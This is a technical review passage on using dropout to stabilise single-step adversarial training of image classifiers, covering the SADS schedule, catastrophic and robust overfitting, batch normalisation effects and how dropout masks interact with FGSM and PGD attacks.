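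Two of their other experiments help rule out simple explanations for any benefit of dropout: that it works like averaging many networks, as is commonly thought, or that any noise during training helps. When they averaged twelve separately trained networks, an attack on the whole ensemble still succeeded on 91.1% of images. Training with random noise of up to 0.25 per pixel left the error on FGSM examples at 86% to 90%, because random changes mostly cancel out in a weighted sum, while an attacker's changes all push the same way.

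The second negative result is more relevant, since it comes from adversarial training. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained Inception v3, a large convolutional network, on ImageNet with single-step attacks. Disabling dropout, label smoothing (training with slightly less than fully confident labels) or both reduced clean accuracy by 0.1 to 0.5 points but increased accuracy on adversarial examples by 1 to 1.5 points, so dropout was, if anything, slightly harmful to robustness.

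Here the placement explanation is plausible, because Inception v3 conventionally has a single dropout layer, just before the final classifier. But the result combines dropout with label smoothing, and Kurakin and colleagues do not name the attack they used to measure the gain of 1 to 1.5 points. If it was a single-step attack, the gain may not reflect greater robustness. When they trained on FGSM examples, their network classified 88.7% of FGSM images correctly at a budget of 8/255, compared with 76.6% of clean images. They call this effect label leaking, because FGSM uses the true label to compute its perturbation and the network can learn to infer the label from that perturbation.

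### Dropout as a penalty on large weights

Linear regression is the one case in which the effect of dropout has a simple exact form. Suppose a model predicts y from inputs x_j with weights w_j, and a dropout layer with mask r acts on the inputs. The prediction is

$$\hat y = \sum_j w_j\,\frac{r_j x_j}{1-p}$$

The rescaling keeps the average over all masks at Σ w_j x_j, and each term has variance w_j² x_j² p/(1 − p). The draws are independent, so the variances add. The expected squared error is the squared error of the average prediction plus the variance of the prediction:

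$$\mathbb{E}_r\big[(y-\hat y)^2\big] = \Big(y-\sum_j w_jx_j\Big)^2 + \frac{p}{1-p}\sum_j x_j^2w_j^2$$

The first term is the ordinary loss, and the second is a penalty on large weights. The factor p/(1 − p) is 0.67 at p = 0.4, 1 at p = 0.5 and 4 at p = 0.8, so raising the dropout rate from 0.5 to 0.8 quadruples the penalty.

This is close to ridge regression, which penalizes the sum of squared weights, except that dropout scales each squared weight by the size of its input. *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (2013) shows that the two are equivalent once each input is rescaled to a common size. *Ridge Regularization* (2020) describes the practical effect as spreading the prediction across variables. Two equally informative inputs with weights of 1 each incur half the penalty of one such input with a weight of 2, so the model relies on both.

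The same algebra shows how channel dropout differs from unit dropout. If all the inputs in a feature map c share one random draw, the penalty becomes

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_c\Big(\sum_{j\in c}w_jx_j\Big)^2$$

Channel dropout penalises the total contribution of each map, while unit dropout penalises the contribution of each position separately. If a map has 64 positions and each adds 0.1 to the prediction, the penalty at p = 0.5 is 0.64 with unit dropout and 40.96 with channel dropout. A network can largely avoid the unit penalty by spreading a pattern over many positions of one map, but it has to spread its reliance over different filters to avoid the channel penalty.

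None of this carries over exactly to deep networks. Even classification with a single layer behaves differently. Take logistic regression with one input equal to 1, a weight of w, and p = 0.5. On average, dropout adds

$$\tfrac12\ln 2+\tfrac12\ln\big(1+e^{2w}\big)-\ln\big(1+e^{w}\big)$$

to the loss. This is 0.10 at w = 1 and 0.34 at w = 5, and it never exceeds 0.35. In linear regression, the penalties for the same two weights would be 1 and 25. *On the Inductive Bias of Dropout* (2014) proves that the penalty stays bounded in this way as a single weight grows. It also proves that with several weights the penalty can fall as one of them moves away from zero. A classifier with dropout may therefore keep some very large weights.

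Srivastava and colleagues say it is not obvious how to obtain an equivalent penalty for more complicated models. The formula also describes an average over masks, while training uses one mask at a time. *Asymptotics of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Dropout Regularization in Linear Models* (2024) treats that randomness as a serious difficulty even for linear models. The derivation is best understood as a reason to expect dropout to discourage reliance on a few features in the layers where it acts.

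Some evidence suggests that dropout has less influence on the lower layers of a ReLU network. In *Maxout Networks*, Goodfellow, Warde-Farley and colleagues argue that dropout amounts to ordinary training wherever the gradient barely changes with the dropout mask. They compared two fully connected networks, one with maxout units and one with ReLUs. The variance of the gradient across masks was 1.4 times larger with maxout at the output weights and 3.4 times larger at the first layer. They attribute the gap to ReLUs that stay at zero and block the gradient. This is a reason not to rely on dropout near the output to regularise the first convolutional layer, although they used dropout throughout their networks and did not test this directly.

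### A single filter that destroys local linearity

The best reason to regularise the convolutional layers comes from a much simpler network than LeNet+. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a network with one convolutional layer of four filters on CIFAR-10, using FGSM at a budget of 10/255. It suffered catastrophic overfitting, as deep networks do. Afterwards, one of the four filters had become a variant of the Laplace filter, which detects edges and strongly amplifies fine-grained noise. This filter and its outgoing weights had grown far larger than the others.

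When they set that filter to zero, gradient alignment, which measures how nearly linear the loss is around an image, rose from 0.08 to 0.71, about its value before the collapse.

One filter can disrupt the gradient this much because of the ReLU. On a clean image, the filter's output was negative at most positions, so the ReLU set it to zero there and those positions contributed nothing to the input gradient. A small amount of random noise made the output positive at nearly half of the positions, so the gradient at the noisy image came from a largely different set of positions. If 5% of positions are active on the clean image and 50% on the noisy one, with equal outgoing weights, the cosine between the two gradients is at most √(0.05/0.5), or about 0.32. FGSM fails because it uses the gradient at the clean image to predict the loss at the perturbed one.

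Channel dropout removes this filter completely in a fraction p of training passes, so the rest of the network has to classify images without it in those passes. The penalty above discourages one filter from contributing much more than the others. Dropout after fully connected hidden layers could not have affected this filter, because the network had no such layers.

The same finding suggests why dropout might help only in combination with adversarial training. In the linear case, dropout does not penalise a weight on examples where its input is zero, as *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* points out for rare features. The Laplace-like filter is mostly inactive on clean images, so dropout would hardly penalise it in normal training, but would do so in adversarial training, where perturbed images activate it. This would explain Vivek and Babu's control result, but they did not examine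 individual filters.

*Maxout Networks* leads to a similar prediction through a different argument. It argues that dropout encourages units to behave linearly over a wide region around each training input, because a unit has to respond similarly whichever of its inputs are missing. Linearity does not protect a network, and Goodfellow and colleagues consider it the cause of adversarial examples. In FGSM training, however, it keeps the attack accurate, so the network continues to receive useful adversarial examples. Dropout could therefore be valuable in FGSM training even if it gives no protection in normal training. But masks and adversarial perturbations push a unit's inputs in different directions, and linearity in one direction does not guarantee linearity in the other.

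It is not clear how much of this applies to deep networks. Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not find particular filters responsible for the collapse in deeper networks. Zhao and colleagues found a few outlying weights in collapsed networks, and suppressing them prevented the collapse, which weakly supports a similar account. Deleting a filter from a trained network also differs from dropping it at random during training, when the network can adapt. The figure of 0.71 measures gradient alignment, so it shows that the network became more linear, not that it became robust.

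### Whether varied perturbations explain the benefit

A rival explanation is that dropout helps simply by adding randomness. If the masks are active during the attack, the gradient for the same image changes from one pass to the next, and so does the FGSM perturbation. The network would then train on a wider range of attacks. Wong and colleagues gave a similar reason for starting FGSM from a random point. If this is right, the location of the dropout layers matters much less, as long as they make the perturbations vary enough.

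Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained only on full-size PGD perturbations, and their results count against one version of this idea. Over five runs, robust accuracy averaged 50.64% (standard deviation 0.23 points), compared with 50.48% (0.20 points) for standard PGD training, so the two methods were indistinguishable.

This does not rule out every benefit of variety, because PGD from a random start can still produce different combinations of +ε and −ε for the same image. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli tested variety more directly by using FGSM from a random start but computing the gradient at a blend of that starting point and a second random point. Before any collapse, changing the blend left the variety of the perturbations almost unchanged. But the network collapsed earlier when the second point had more weight, so variety did not protect it when the gradient was computed away from the starting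 point.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion propose instead that a random start helps because it makes the average perturbation smaller, which keeps it within the region where the loss is nearly linear. With early stopping on CIFAR-10, plain FGSM with no randomness reached 45.35% robust accuracy at a step of 7/255 but only 36.35% at the full step of 8/255, while FGSM with a random start reached 45.60%. When Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli trained for 200 epochs without early stopping, plain FGSM still collapsed at steps of 6/255 or more. They also enlarged randomly started perturbations to the same overall length as FGSM's and avoided a collapse in some settings, so the direction of the perturbation matters as well as its size.

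These experiments make it unlikely that variety alone explains dropout's effect, but the evidence is indirect because none of them used dropout. A random starting point changes only the attack, while dropout also changes the weight update.

More direct tests would take fairly little compute on a network as small as LeNet+. Training with dropout after the convolutional layers alone, at several rates, would show whether those layers are responsible for the gain. Measuring gradient alignment during training with each placement would show whether dropout keeps the loss locally linear. Removing filters one at a time from the trained networks would show whether dropout prevents any one of them from dominating. Vivek and Babu's placement experiment measured only accuracy, so it supports the practical claim that more dropout in more places helped LeNet+ on MNIST, but the claims about penalties, filters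 and linearity remain inferences.

### Channel or unit dropout

The reasons to use channel dropout after convolutions are the penalty above and Tompson and colleagues' finding that neighbouring positions carry nearly the same information. A fully connected layer has no feature maps to drop, so unit dropout is the natural choice there.

Channel dropout gives the same result before or after ReLU and max pooling, because it multiplies a whole map by either zero or 1/(1 − p), and scaling a map this way has the same effect before either operation as after it. Unit dropout also gives the same result before or after a ReLU, but its position relative to max pooling matters. If it removes the largest value in a block before pooling, the next largest takes its place, so part of the noise disappears.

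Channel dropout needs more care in narrow layers, where the number of active maps varies proportionally more from image to image. At p = 0.4, the first layer of LeNet+ keeps an average of about 19 of its 32 maps, with a standard deviation of 2.8, or about 14% of the average. In the fully connected layer of 1,024 units, the corresponding figure is under 3%. Srivastava and colleagues suggest making up for dropped units by widening the layer by a factor of 1/(1 − p), which would give the first layer of LeNet+ 53 maps instead of 32. In their convolutional networks, they also used less dropout near the input, with rates of 0.1 on the image, 0.25 after the first two convolutional layers and 0.5 from there on. SADS uses one rate everywhere, which is simpler but may drop too much in the early layers.

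### Residual blocks

Most modern image networks consist of residual blocks, in which a shortcut carries the input past a few layers and adds it to their output. The effect of putting dropout "after every non-linear layer" can therefore depend on whether a ReLU comes before or after this addition.

Dropout inside a residual block affects only what the block adds, and the shortcut still carries the earlier features forward. Dropout after the sum removes earlier features too, and these removals accumulate from block to block. ResNet-18 has eight residual blocks, so with dropout after every sum at p = 0.1, a signal travelling along the shortcuts survives all eight masks with probability 0.9⁸, or about 43%. At p = 0.5, the probability is about 0.4%.

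In the original ResNet design, each block ends with a ReLU after the sum, so following the rule literally puts dropout on the shortcut path. WideResNet-28-10, which Vivek and Babu used for CIFAR-10, applies its ReLUs before the convolutions inside the block, so the rule mostly keeps dropout off the shortcuts. Their CIFAR-10 result therefore supports dropout inside the blocks more than dropout after the sums, which makes inside the blocks the safer starting point for other residual networks.

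### Batch normalisation

Batch normalisation rescales each channel to a mean of zero and a variance of one within each training batch. It also keeps running averages of the mean and variance, which it uses at test time. Dropout noise makes activations vary more during training than at test time, when dropout is off. The stored variance is therefore too large for test data, and batch normalisation divides test activations by too large a standard deviation.

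For a value with mean μ and variance σ², the variance with dropout is

$$\sigma^2+\frac{p}{1-p}\,(\sigma^2+\mu^2)$$

Suppose the value is the output of a ReLU whose input follows a standard normal distribution. Its variance is 0.34 without dropout and 0.84 with dropout at p = 0.5. If a batch normalisation layer directly follows the dropout layer, the standard deviation of its output at test time would be only 64% of that in training, or 93% at p = 0.1. These ratios stay the same if a convolution comes between the two layers and its inputs are uncorrelated. Dropout then increases the variance of the convolution's output by p/(1 − p) times the average of Σ x_j²w_j², which is the penalty from linear regression. The same extra variance therefore causes both the regularising effect and the mismatch, so increasing one tends to increase the other.

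The placement experiment does not test this conflict, because LeNet+ has no batch normalisation. WideResNet-28-10 does, and SADS still came close to PGD training on it. The falling dropout rate probably helps, because it gives the running averages time to adjust to a network without dropout, which a fixed rate does not. In that run the rate reached zero halfway through the 100 epochs, leaving 50 epochs for the adjustment.

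Checkpoints from the first half of training still have the mismatch, which can make a network look less accurate than it is. Before testing these checkpoints, it is sensible to recompute the stored averages by passing training images through the network with dropout off. Another option is to put dropout only after the last batch normalisation layer, but in most convolutional networks that means returning to the traditional placement near the output.

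Adversarial training creates a separate problem for the stored averages, because adversarial and clean images can have different statistics. Kurakin and colleagues found it important for each batch to contain both, and they replaced 16 of every 32 clean images with adversarial versions. SADS replaces all of them, so its averages come entirely from FGSM examples. Adding clean images to the batches to correct this also changes the training objective, so the result is best compared with a run that uses the same mixture without dropout.

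## Choosing the dropout rate and its schedule

Vivek and Babu chose a decreasing dropout rate for SADS because they found it hard to pick a fixed rate. Too little dropout let the network overfit to FGSM examples, and too much made it underfit.

### Fixed rates

For LeNet+ on MNIST, the best fixed dropout rate was p = 0.4. Clean accuracy fell at higher rates, which is good evidence of underfitting, because overfitting to FGSM leaves clean accuracy high.

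There is little reason to expect 0.4 to suit other networks, and Vivek and Babu themselves say the right rate depends on the network. LeNet+ has only three dropout layers, and a deeper network with the same rate after every layer receives noise at many more points. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Dropout Reduces Underfitting*, suggest that this is why vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, are so sensitive to the dropout rate. In ordinary training on ImageNet, a fixed rate of 0.1 lowered a small transformer's accuracy from 73.9% to 67.9%. They also found that the best fixed rate falls as the training set grows or the network shrinks, and can be zero.

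### The falling schedule

SADS sets the dropout rate at iteration t to

$$p(t)=\max\left(0,\;P_d\left(1-\frac{t}{r_d\,T}\right)\right)$$

Here T is the total number of training iterations, P_d is the initial dropout rate, and r_d is the fraction of training after which the rate reaches zero. The rate falls linearly until then and stays at zero afterwards. All dropout layers share the same rate, and the algorithm updates it after every batch.

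For CIFAR-10, Vivek and Babu trained for 100 epochs with P_d = 0.5 and r_d = 0.5, so the rate reaches zero after 50 epochs. At epoch 10 it is 0.5 × (1 − 10/50) = 0.4, at epoch 25 it is 0.25, and from epoch 50 the network trains without dropout. Their settings for all three datasets were:

| Dataset | Epochs | P_d | r_d | Rate after a quarter of training | Rate reaches zero | Average rate over the run |
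|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 50 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 | Epoch 25 | 0.20 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 50 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.53 | Midway through epoch 38 | 0.30 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | Epoch 50 | 0.125 |

The average dropout rate under SADS is P_d × r_d / 2. On MNIST this is half the best fixed rate of 0.4, but the average understates the effect of early dropout because the noise grows with p/(1 − p), which rises faster than p. Averaged over the run, this factor is 0.51 for the MNIST schedule and 0.67 for a fixed rate of 0.4, so SADS applies slightly less noise than the best fixed rate. About 86% of the schedule's noise comes in the first quarter of training.

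### How sensitive SADS is to its settings

Vivek and Babu varied the initial dropout rate P_d and r_d one at a time while training LeNet+ on MNIST, and measured accuracy on validation images under 40-step PGD. They tried P_d from 0.3 to 0.9, and robustness rose up to about 0.8 and then fell, which they attribute to underfitting. They also varied r_d from 1/4 to 1 and found that robustness was lower when r_d was below 0.5.

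They attribute the second result to the high learning rate early in training, when the network can easily overfit to FGSM examples. Dropout that ends too soon leaves the network unprotected during this period.

This is plausible. In FGSM training without dropout, the loss ratio on MNIST fell below 1 after about 2,000 iterations, or roughly four epochs if each batch holds 128 images. At r_d = 1/4, dropout lasts for 12.5 epochs, yet robustness still suffered. So the danger seems to last much longer than a network without dropout takes to fail. A high learning rate could prolong it, because larger updates move the weights further. If the harmful movement is random drift, as Pan proposes, dividing the learning rate by 10 divides the variance that each step adds by 100.

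But the test does not isolate the learning rate, because lowering r_d also reduces the total amount of dropout. If P_d was 0.8 throughout, the average rate fell from 0.4 at r_d = 1 to 0.1 at r_d = 1/4, and the network may have needed more dropout than that. Keeping the dropout schedule fixed and changing when the learning rate is cut would test the explanation better.

Changing one setting at a time also does not test combinations of settings. A high P_d with a low r_d may work as well as a lower P_d with a higher r_d, since both keep the dropout rate above a given level for a while. The rate stays above q until iteration r_d T (1 − q/P_d). For q = 0.4, this happens after 12.5 epochs with the MNIST settings and 10 epochs with the CIFAR-10 settings. Vivek and Babu report no sensitivity tests on CIFAR-10, where the choice is harder and training takes far longer.

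### Whether temporary protection is enough

SADS relies on the network staying robust after dropout ends, even though FGSM training continues. The network did stay robust on CIFAR-10, where accuracy under seven-step PGD averaged 45.66% over three runs after 50 epochs without dropout.

Pan has independent evidence that a temporary remedy can work. In one run of Pan's single-step method, resetting the weights to their running average at epoch 18, around when the run would otherwise have collapsed, prevented the collapse without any later intervention. The finished network had 49.99% accuracy under AutoAttack. However, the method also penalises differences between clean and adversarial outputs, and resetting the weights did not rescue plain FGSM training.

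Some evidence points the other way. Another of Pan's runs collapsed five times in 31 epochs. Zhao and colleagues found that penalizing squared weights did not keep fast adversarial training stable, and the network lost its robustness in the later stages. When they clipped the weights instead, catastrophic overfitting could return at any point. Rice and colleagues trained to convergence using randomly started FGSM with a step of 10/255, which Wong and colleagues had recommended for much shorter runs. The network eventually collapsed.

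Longer training therefore needs new tests even if r_d stays the same, because doubling T doubles the time both with and without dropout. The CIFAR-10 result supports training for 50 epochs without dropout under one learning-rate schedule, and it would be risky to assume the same for 100.

### The low learning rate at the end of training

Robust overfitting presents a different timing problem, because it usually begins after the learning rate falls. Rice and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, starting with a learning rate of 0.1 and dividing it by 10 at epochs 100 and 150. In that schedule, SADS with r_d = 0.5 would switch dropout off at epoch 100, just before robust overfitting began.

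In *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) found that robust overfitting did not appear by the end of a PGD training run when they kept the learning rate constant, but followed immediately whenever they cut it. They also divided the learning rate at epoch 100 by factors between 1 and 20, and larger cuts produced more severe overfitting.

They explain this as a contest between the attack and the network. With a high learning rate, the network cannot fit the fine details that the attack exploits in individual training images, but a lower rate allows it to memorise them. To check this, they collected training adversarial examples that the network misclassified at epoch 60 and tested later checkpoints on them. Without a learning-rate cut, later checkpoints classified fewer than 25% correctly. After a cut, they classified most of them correctly, but this improvement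 did not carry over to test images.

Robust overfitting may depend more on the level of the learning rate than on the cut itself. On SVHN, it began before any cut, and Rice and colleagues suggest this was because their starting rate of 0.01 was probably already below the threshold at which overfitting begins.

Keeping the learning rate high is a poor solution, because the first cut to the rate also produces the most robust checkpoint. In runs with a smaller network, the lowest robust test error was 46.7% when the learning rate fell from 0.1 to 0.01, but 49.3% when it fell only to 0.05.

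Besides the learning rate, *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) lists momentum, the limited number of training images, and differences between the attacks used for training and testing as causes of robust overfitting. Models trained with Muon, a recent optimiser, reached about 40–44% robust accuracy against several kinds of perturbation by epochs 10 to 15, compared with 25–35% for standard stochastic gradient descent. Several Muon runs still developed robust overfitting later. Because training progresses faster with Muon, a dropout schedule tuned in epochs for another optimiser may end at the wrong time.

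### What this means for multi-step training

The SADS schedule is a poor fit for PGD training. PGD training rarely suffers the early collapse that SADS aims to prevent, so heavy dropout at the start could slow learning for little benefit. The schedule may also have already removed dropout by the time robust overfitting begins.

If dropout can reduce robust overfitting, it probably needs to be active after the learning rate falls. Wang and colleagues had some success restraining the network at that stage in other ways, including a smaller learning-rate cut and a modified training objective. They also strengthened the attack. Using dropout at that stage would follow the same logic, but they did not test it.

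The effect would probably be small, though, since dropout made little difference to memorisation in Dong and colleagues' TRADES runs. Rice and colleagues did not test dropout, but the weight penalties they tried either failed to prevent robust overfitting or restricted the network too much. Late dropout would also mean that batch normalisation's stored statistics do not match the finished network.

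Early stopping is simpler than choosing a dropout rate and schedule. Rice and colleagues chose a checkpoint using 1,000 held-out images and reached 46.9% robust test error, almost the same as the 46.7% from choosing on the test set. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* also recommends choosing checkpoints by robust validation accuracy.

The same advice applies to SADS, since single-step training can develop robust overfitting even when it avoids a collapse. Vivek and Babu do not plot robust accuracy during CIFAR-10 training, so the last 50 epochs may have reduced their network's robustness. A shorter run is another option. Rice and colleagues trained with FGSM for 50 epochs, using a learning rate that rose and then fell to zero, and finished with 53.2% robust error, compared with 53.7% at the best checkpoint of their 200-epoch FGSM run.

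### Falling schedule or best fixed rate

Vivek and Babu do not compare SADS with the best fixed dropout rate after tuning both equally. They swept both the fixed rate and P_d on LeNet+ with the same attack, so comparing the best accuracy from each sweep would be reasonable, but they plot the results without giving the numerical values.

The main objection to a fixed dropout rate in the SADS paper is that the rate is hard to choose. But SADS replaces that one setting with two, and robustness also peaks at a particular value of one of them, P_d, which leaves a serious gap in the case for the schedule. The schedule could still be easier to tune if robustness changed less around that peak than around the best fixed rate. Showing this would require plotting robustness against P_d and against the fixed rate side by side, preferably on CIFAR-10.

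A fair comparison would also separate the timing of dropout from its amount. A rate that falls from 0.8 to zero over the whole run has the same average as a fixed rate of 0.4, but a higher average noise factor. Reversing the schedule, so that the rate rises from zero to 0.8, preserves both averages and changes only the timing. If early overfitting is the problem, the falling schedule should produce a clearly more robust model than the rising one.

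### Schedules from ordinary training

Gradually reducing the dropout rate during training predates SADS. Rennie, Dognin and colleagues (2015) used this method, called annealed dropout, for speech recognition in *Annealed dropout trained maxout networks for improved LVCSR*. SADS applies much the same idea to adversarial training, with r_d controlling when dropout ends.

Morerio, Cavazza and colleagues (2017), in *Curriculum Dropout*, recommend the opposite. A network with random initial weights has no harmful co-adaptations to break up, they argue, so overfitting is unlikely at the start and dropout is unnecessary. Written as a probability of dropping a unit, their schedule is

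$$p(t)=\bar p\,\big(1-e^{-10t/T}\big)$$

where p̄ is the final rate. On CIFAR-10, a network without dropout had 73.06% clean accuracy. Their rising schedule added 0.62 points and fixed dropout added 0.22, while a falling schedule lost 0.68. The falling schedule did worse than fixed dropout on all seven datasets. However, they took the rates from earlier recommendations and did not tune them separately for each schedule. A schedule that falls from the same rate applies less dropout in total, so this comparison also mixes timing with amount. They kept the learning rate constant, which leaves open how the schedules would interact with a learning-rate cut.

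Curriculum Dropout raises the dropout rate during training and SADS lowers it, but both apply substantial dropout at epoch 20, around the time Pan's plain FGSM runs collapsed. With p̄ = 0.5 and 100 epochs, Curriculum Dropout's rate is 0.32 at epoch 10 and 0.43 at epoch 20. The CIFAR-10 schedule in SADS has fallen to 0.30 by epoch 20. Curriculum Dropout might therefore also prevent catastrophic overfitting, and it would keep dropout active at the end of training.

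Liu and colleagues call a network underfitting if it generalises better without standard dropout. For these networks they propose early dropout, which is active only at the beginning of training. They call a network overfitting if it generalises better with standard dropout, and for these networks they propose late dropout, which starts after an initial period without dropout.

They compared several schedules on a small vision transformer trained on clean ImageNet images, tuning the rate separately for each:

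| Schedule | Accuracy | Final training loss |
|---|---|---|
| No dropout | 76.3% | 3.033 |
| Constant rate | 71.5% | 3.437 |
| Linear increase | 75.2% | 3.285 |
| Linear decrease | 74.7% | 3.113 |
| Annealed dropout | 76.3% | 3.004 |
| Curriculum Dropout | 70.4% | 3.490 |
| Early dropout | 76.7% | 2.996 |

SADS lacks this kind of comparison. The linear decrease beat the constant rate by 3.2 points, but both were worse than no dropout, so the result mainly shows that this network did not need regularising for most of training.

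Early dropout closely resembles SADS with a small r_d. By default, its rate falls linearly to zero over the first 50 of 600 epochs, equivalent to r_d = 0.083. Durations from 5 to 300 epochs also worked, and a constant or cosine-shaped rate within the early phase did about as well as a linear one. The shape of the decline may therefore matter little in SADS too, but this would need to be tested in adversarial training.

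Early dropout is used for almost the opposite reason to SADS. Liu and colleagues found that for about the first 1,000 iterations, dropout made the gradients from different batches point in more similar directions. It also brought them closer to the gradient for the whole training set, so the network fit the training data better. After that, dropout moved them further from the whole-set gradient. The early effect is unlikely to explain much of SADS, because SADS uses dropout for about 19,500 iterations on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128.

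The late-dropout experiments used stochastic depth, a variant that skips whole residual blocks at random. Leaving it off for the first 50 epochs raised the accuracy of a larger transformer from 81.6% to 82.3%. A linear increase reached 82.1% and the Curriculum Dropout schedule 82.0%. These differences are small but suggest that switching dropout on suddenly need not be harmful. By contrast, Morerio and colleagues had found that sudden switches caused spikes in accuracy and that late ones did lasting damage.

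A more recent example of a rising schedule comes from language-model training. *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout* (2025) increases dropout around the point where a validation curve shows the model starting to memorise limited training data. It argues that strong regularisation before this point slows learning, and that the model memorises the data if regularisation is weak afterwards.

These recommendations conflict less than they appear to, because they address different failures. Curriculum Dropout, late dropout and the language-model schedule target ordinary overfitting, which develops late. Early dropout targets noisy gradients at the start of training. SADS targets overfitting to FGSM, which can begin within a few epochs. When to use dropout should depend on when the failure occurs, and a schedule's success in ordinary training is weak evidence that it will work in adversarial training.

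### A tuning procedure

The following procedure is for single-step training. It starts by locating the failure, as the language-model schedule does, and includes a fair test of fixed dropout.

1. Train once without dropout, recording R_ε and PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images. If robustness never collapses, SADS has no obvious problem to solve.
2. Try fixed rates of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and keep the best as a baseline.
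3. Start SADS with P_d = 0.5 for a deep residual network or 0.8 for a network as small as LeNet+. Set r_d to 0.5, or higher if dropout would otherwise end before the first learning-rate cut. Leave some epochs without dropout at the end for batch normalisation to adjust.
4. Try a higher and a lower P_d, then vary r_d between 0.5 and 1. Give the fixed-rate baseline as many runs as the schedule.
5. Repeat the best settings with at least three random seeds.

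Repeated runs matter because the differences between settings may be small. The standard deviation of PGD accuracy across Vivek and Babu's three CIFAR-10 runs was 1.26 points. If two settings both vary this much, the difference between their three-run averages has a standard error of about one point, so a one-point advantage is very weak evidence that one setting is better.

If R_ε approaches 1 or PGD-10 accuracy collapses while the dropout rate is still high, P_d is probably too low. A collapse shortly after dropout ends suggests that r_d is too low. Raising P_d could also help in that case, but it risks underfitting earlier in training.

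Too much dropout keeps clean and PGD-10 accuracy low on both training and held-out images. This needs to be measured with dropout off, because the masks themselves raise the training loss. If these accuracies are still climbing quickly when training ends, dropout may have lasted too long, and a lower r_d or a longer run is worth trying.

A sudden rise in clean accuracy is harder to interpret in SADS than in plain FGSM training, because it can result from the end of dropout as well as from a collapse. Liu and colleagues saw training loss fall sharply and test accuracy rise when early dropout stopped. Robust accuracy under PGD-10 distinguishes the two cases, since it should hold steady or improve if the change is harmless. If robust accuracy instead declines slowly after a learning-rate cut, the likely problem is robust overfitting, and using an earlier checkpoint is a better remedy than raising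 P_d.

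## Generating adversarial examples while dropout is active

FGSM training runs the network twice on every batch, once to compute the perturbation and once to update the weights. A dropout layer draws a new mask on each pass, so by default the attack and the update use different thinned networks. A programmer can instead reuse the attack's mask for the update, or switch dropout off during the attack. The choice matters most at high dropout rates, and in SADS it has no effect once the schedule reduces the rate to zero.

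### A network with two units

Suppose two hidden units contribute +0.6 and −0.4 to the gradient of the loss with respect to one pixel. With both units present, the gradient is +0.2, so FGSM raises the pixel by ε and the loss rises by about 0.2ε. If dropout at p = 0.5 then removes the first unit during the weight update, rescaling doubles the second unit's contribution to −0.8. The same perturbation now lowers the loss by 0.8ε, so the network trains on an image that is easier than the original.

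At p = 0.5 there are four equally likely masks:

| Units kept | Gradient | FGSM moves the pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Both | +0.4 | Up |
| First only | +1.2 | Up |
| Second only | −0.8 | Down |
| Neither | 0 | Not at all |

If the attack and the update share a mask, the perturbation always has the right sign, and the loss rises by (0.4 + 1.2 + 0.8 + 0)/4 = 0.6 times ε on average. If the attack runs without dropout, the pixel always moves up, and the average gradient of 0.2 gives a rise of 0.2ε. If the attack uses one mask and the update draws a new one, the attack moves the pixel up half the time and down a quarter of the time, for an average move of 0.25ε. The loss then rises by 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05 times ε on average.

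| Mask during the attack | Average rise during the update, p = 0.5 | Average rise during the update, p = 0.1 | Average rise on the full network, p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in the update | 0.60ε | 0.28ε | 0.05ε |
| No dropout | 0.20ε | 0.20ε | 0.20ε |
| Different from the update | 0.05ε | 0.16ε | 0.05ε |

The attack is strongest when the update reuses the attack's mask and weakest when the update draws a new one. This order holds for any set of contributions if the loss is locally linear and the gradients under all the masks average to the full network's gradient. Deep networks meet these conditions only roughly, so the order is an inference for them.

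The last column seems to favour switching dropout off, because the full network is the one people use after training. But there is also a reason to share the mask. Writing θ_r for the network's weights under mask r,

$$\max_{\delta}\;\mathbb{E}_r\big[L(\theta_r,\,x+\delta,\,y)\big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_r\Big[\max_{\delta}L(\theta_r,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

The left side is the worst that a single perturbation can do to the average thinned network, which the full network approximates. The right side allows a separate perturbation for each mask, as a shared-mask attack does. Reducing the right side should therefore make the full network more robust too. FGSM does not find either maximum exactly, so this argument suggests that shared masks should work but does not prove it.

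Using different masks could also have an advantage. A network that overfits to FGSM may be predicting the label from the perturbation, which might be harder if a different thinned network generated the perturbation. Ensemble adversarial training goes further by generating some perturbations with separately trained networks. In Vivek and Babu's CIFAR-10 tests, it reached only 5% to 19% accuracy under seven-step PGD, better than plain FGSM training but far below SADS.

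### Multi-step attacks

With PGD, the dropout mask can also change between steps of the same attack. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, argue that it should stay fixed. Their method fine-tunes language models by perturbing word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words. It takes K attack steps, collects the weight gradient at each one, and updates the weights once with the average.

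If the mask changes at every step, each step attacks a different network. The perturbation δ_t comes from a gradient computed under the previous mask, so it is not the best choice under the next one. Zhu and colleagues therefore draw one mask per batch and keep it for all K steps. In slightly simplified notation, their objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,r}\left[\frac1K\sum_{t=0}^{K-1}\max_{\delta_t\in\mathcal I_t}L(\theta_r,\,x+\delta_t,\,y)\right]$$

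The set 𝓘_t contains the perturbations within the budget that the attack can reach in t steps from its starting point. The average over r is outside the maximum, so the attack targets one fixed thinned network at a time. Zhu and colleagues write p for the probability that a mask entry is 1, which is one minus the dropout rate.

They tested the fixed mask with three attack steps on RoBERTa, a language model that normally uses dropout during fine-tuning. The scores are medians of five runs on unperturbed validation text:

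| Task | No adversarial training | New mask at each step | One mask for all steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (whether one text implies another) | 85.61 | 87.14 | 88.13 |
| CoLA (whether a sentence is grammatical) | 67.57 | 69.31 | 71.12 |
| MRPC (whether two sentences mean the same) | 90.69 | 90.93 | 91.42 |

The fixed mask did better on all three tasks, but only the CoLA gain is large compared with the variation between runs (a standard deviation of about one point). The comparison also leaves out robustness, so it is weak evidence about adversarial training on images.

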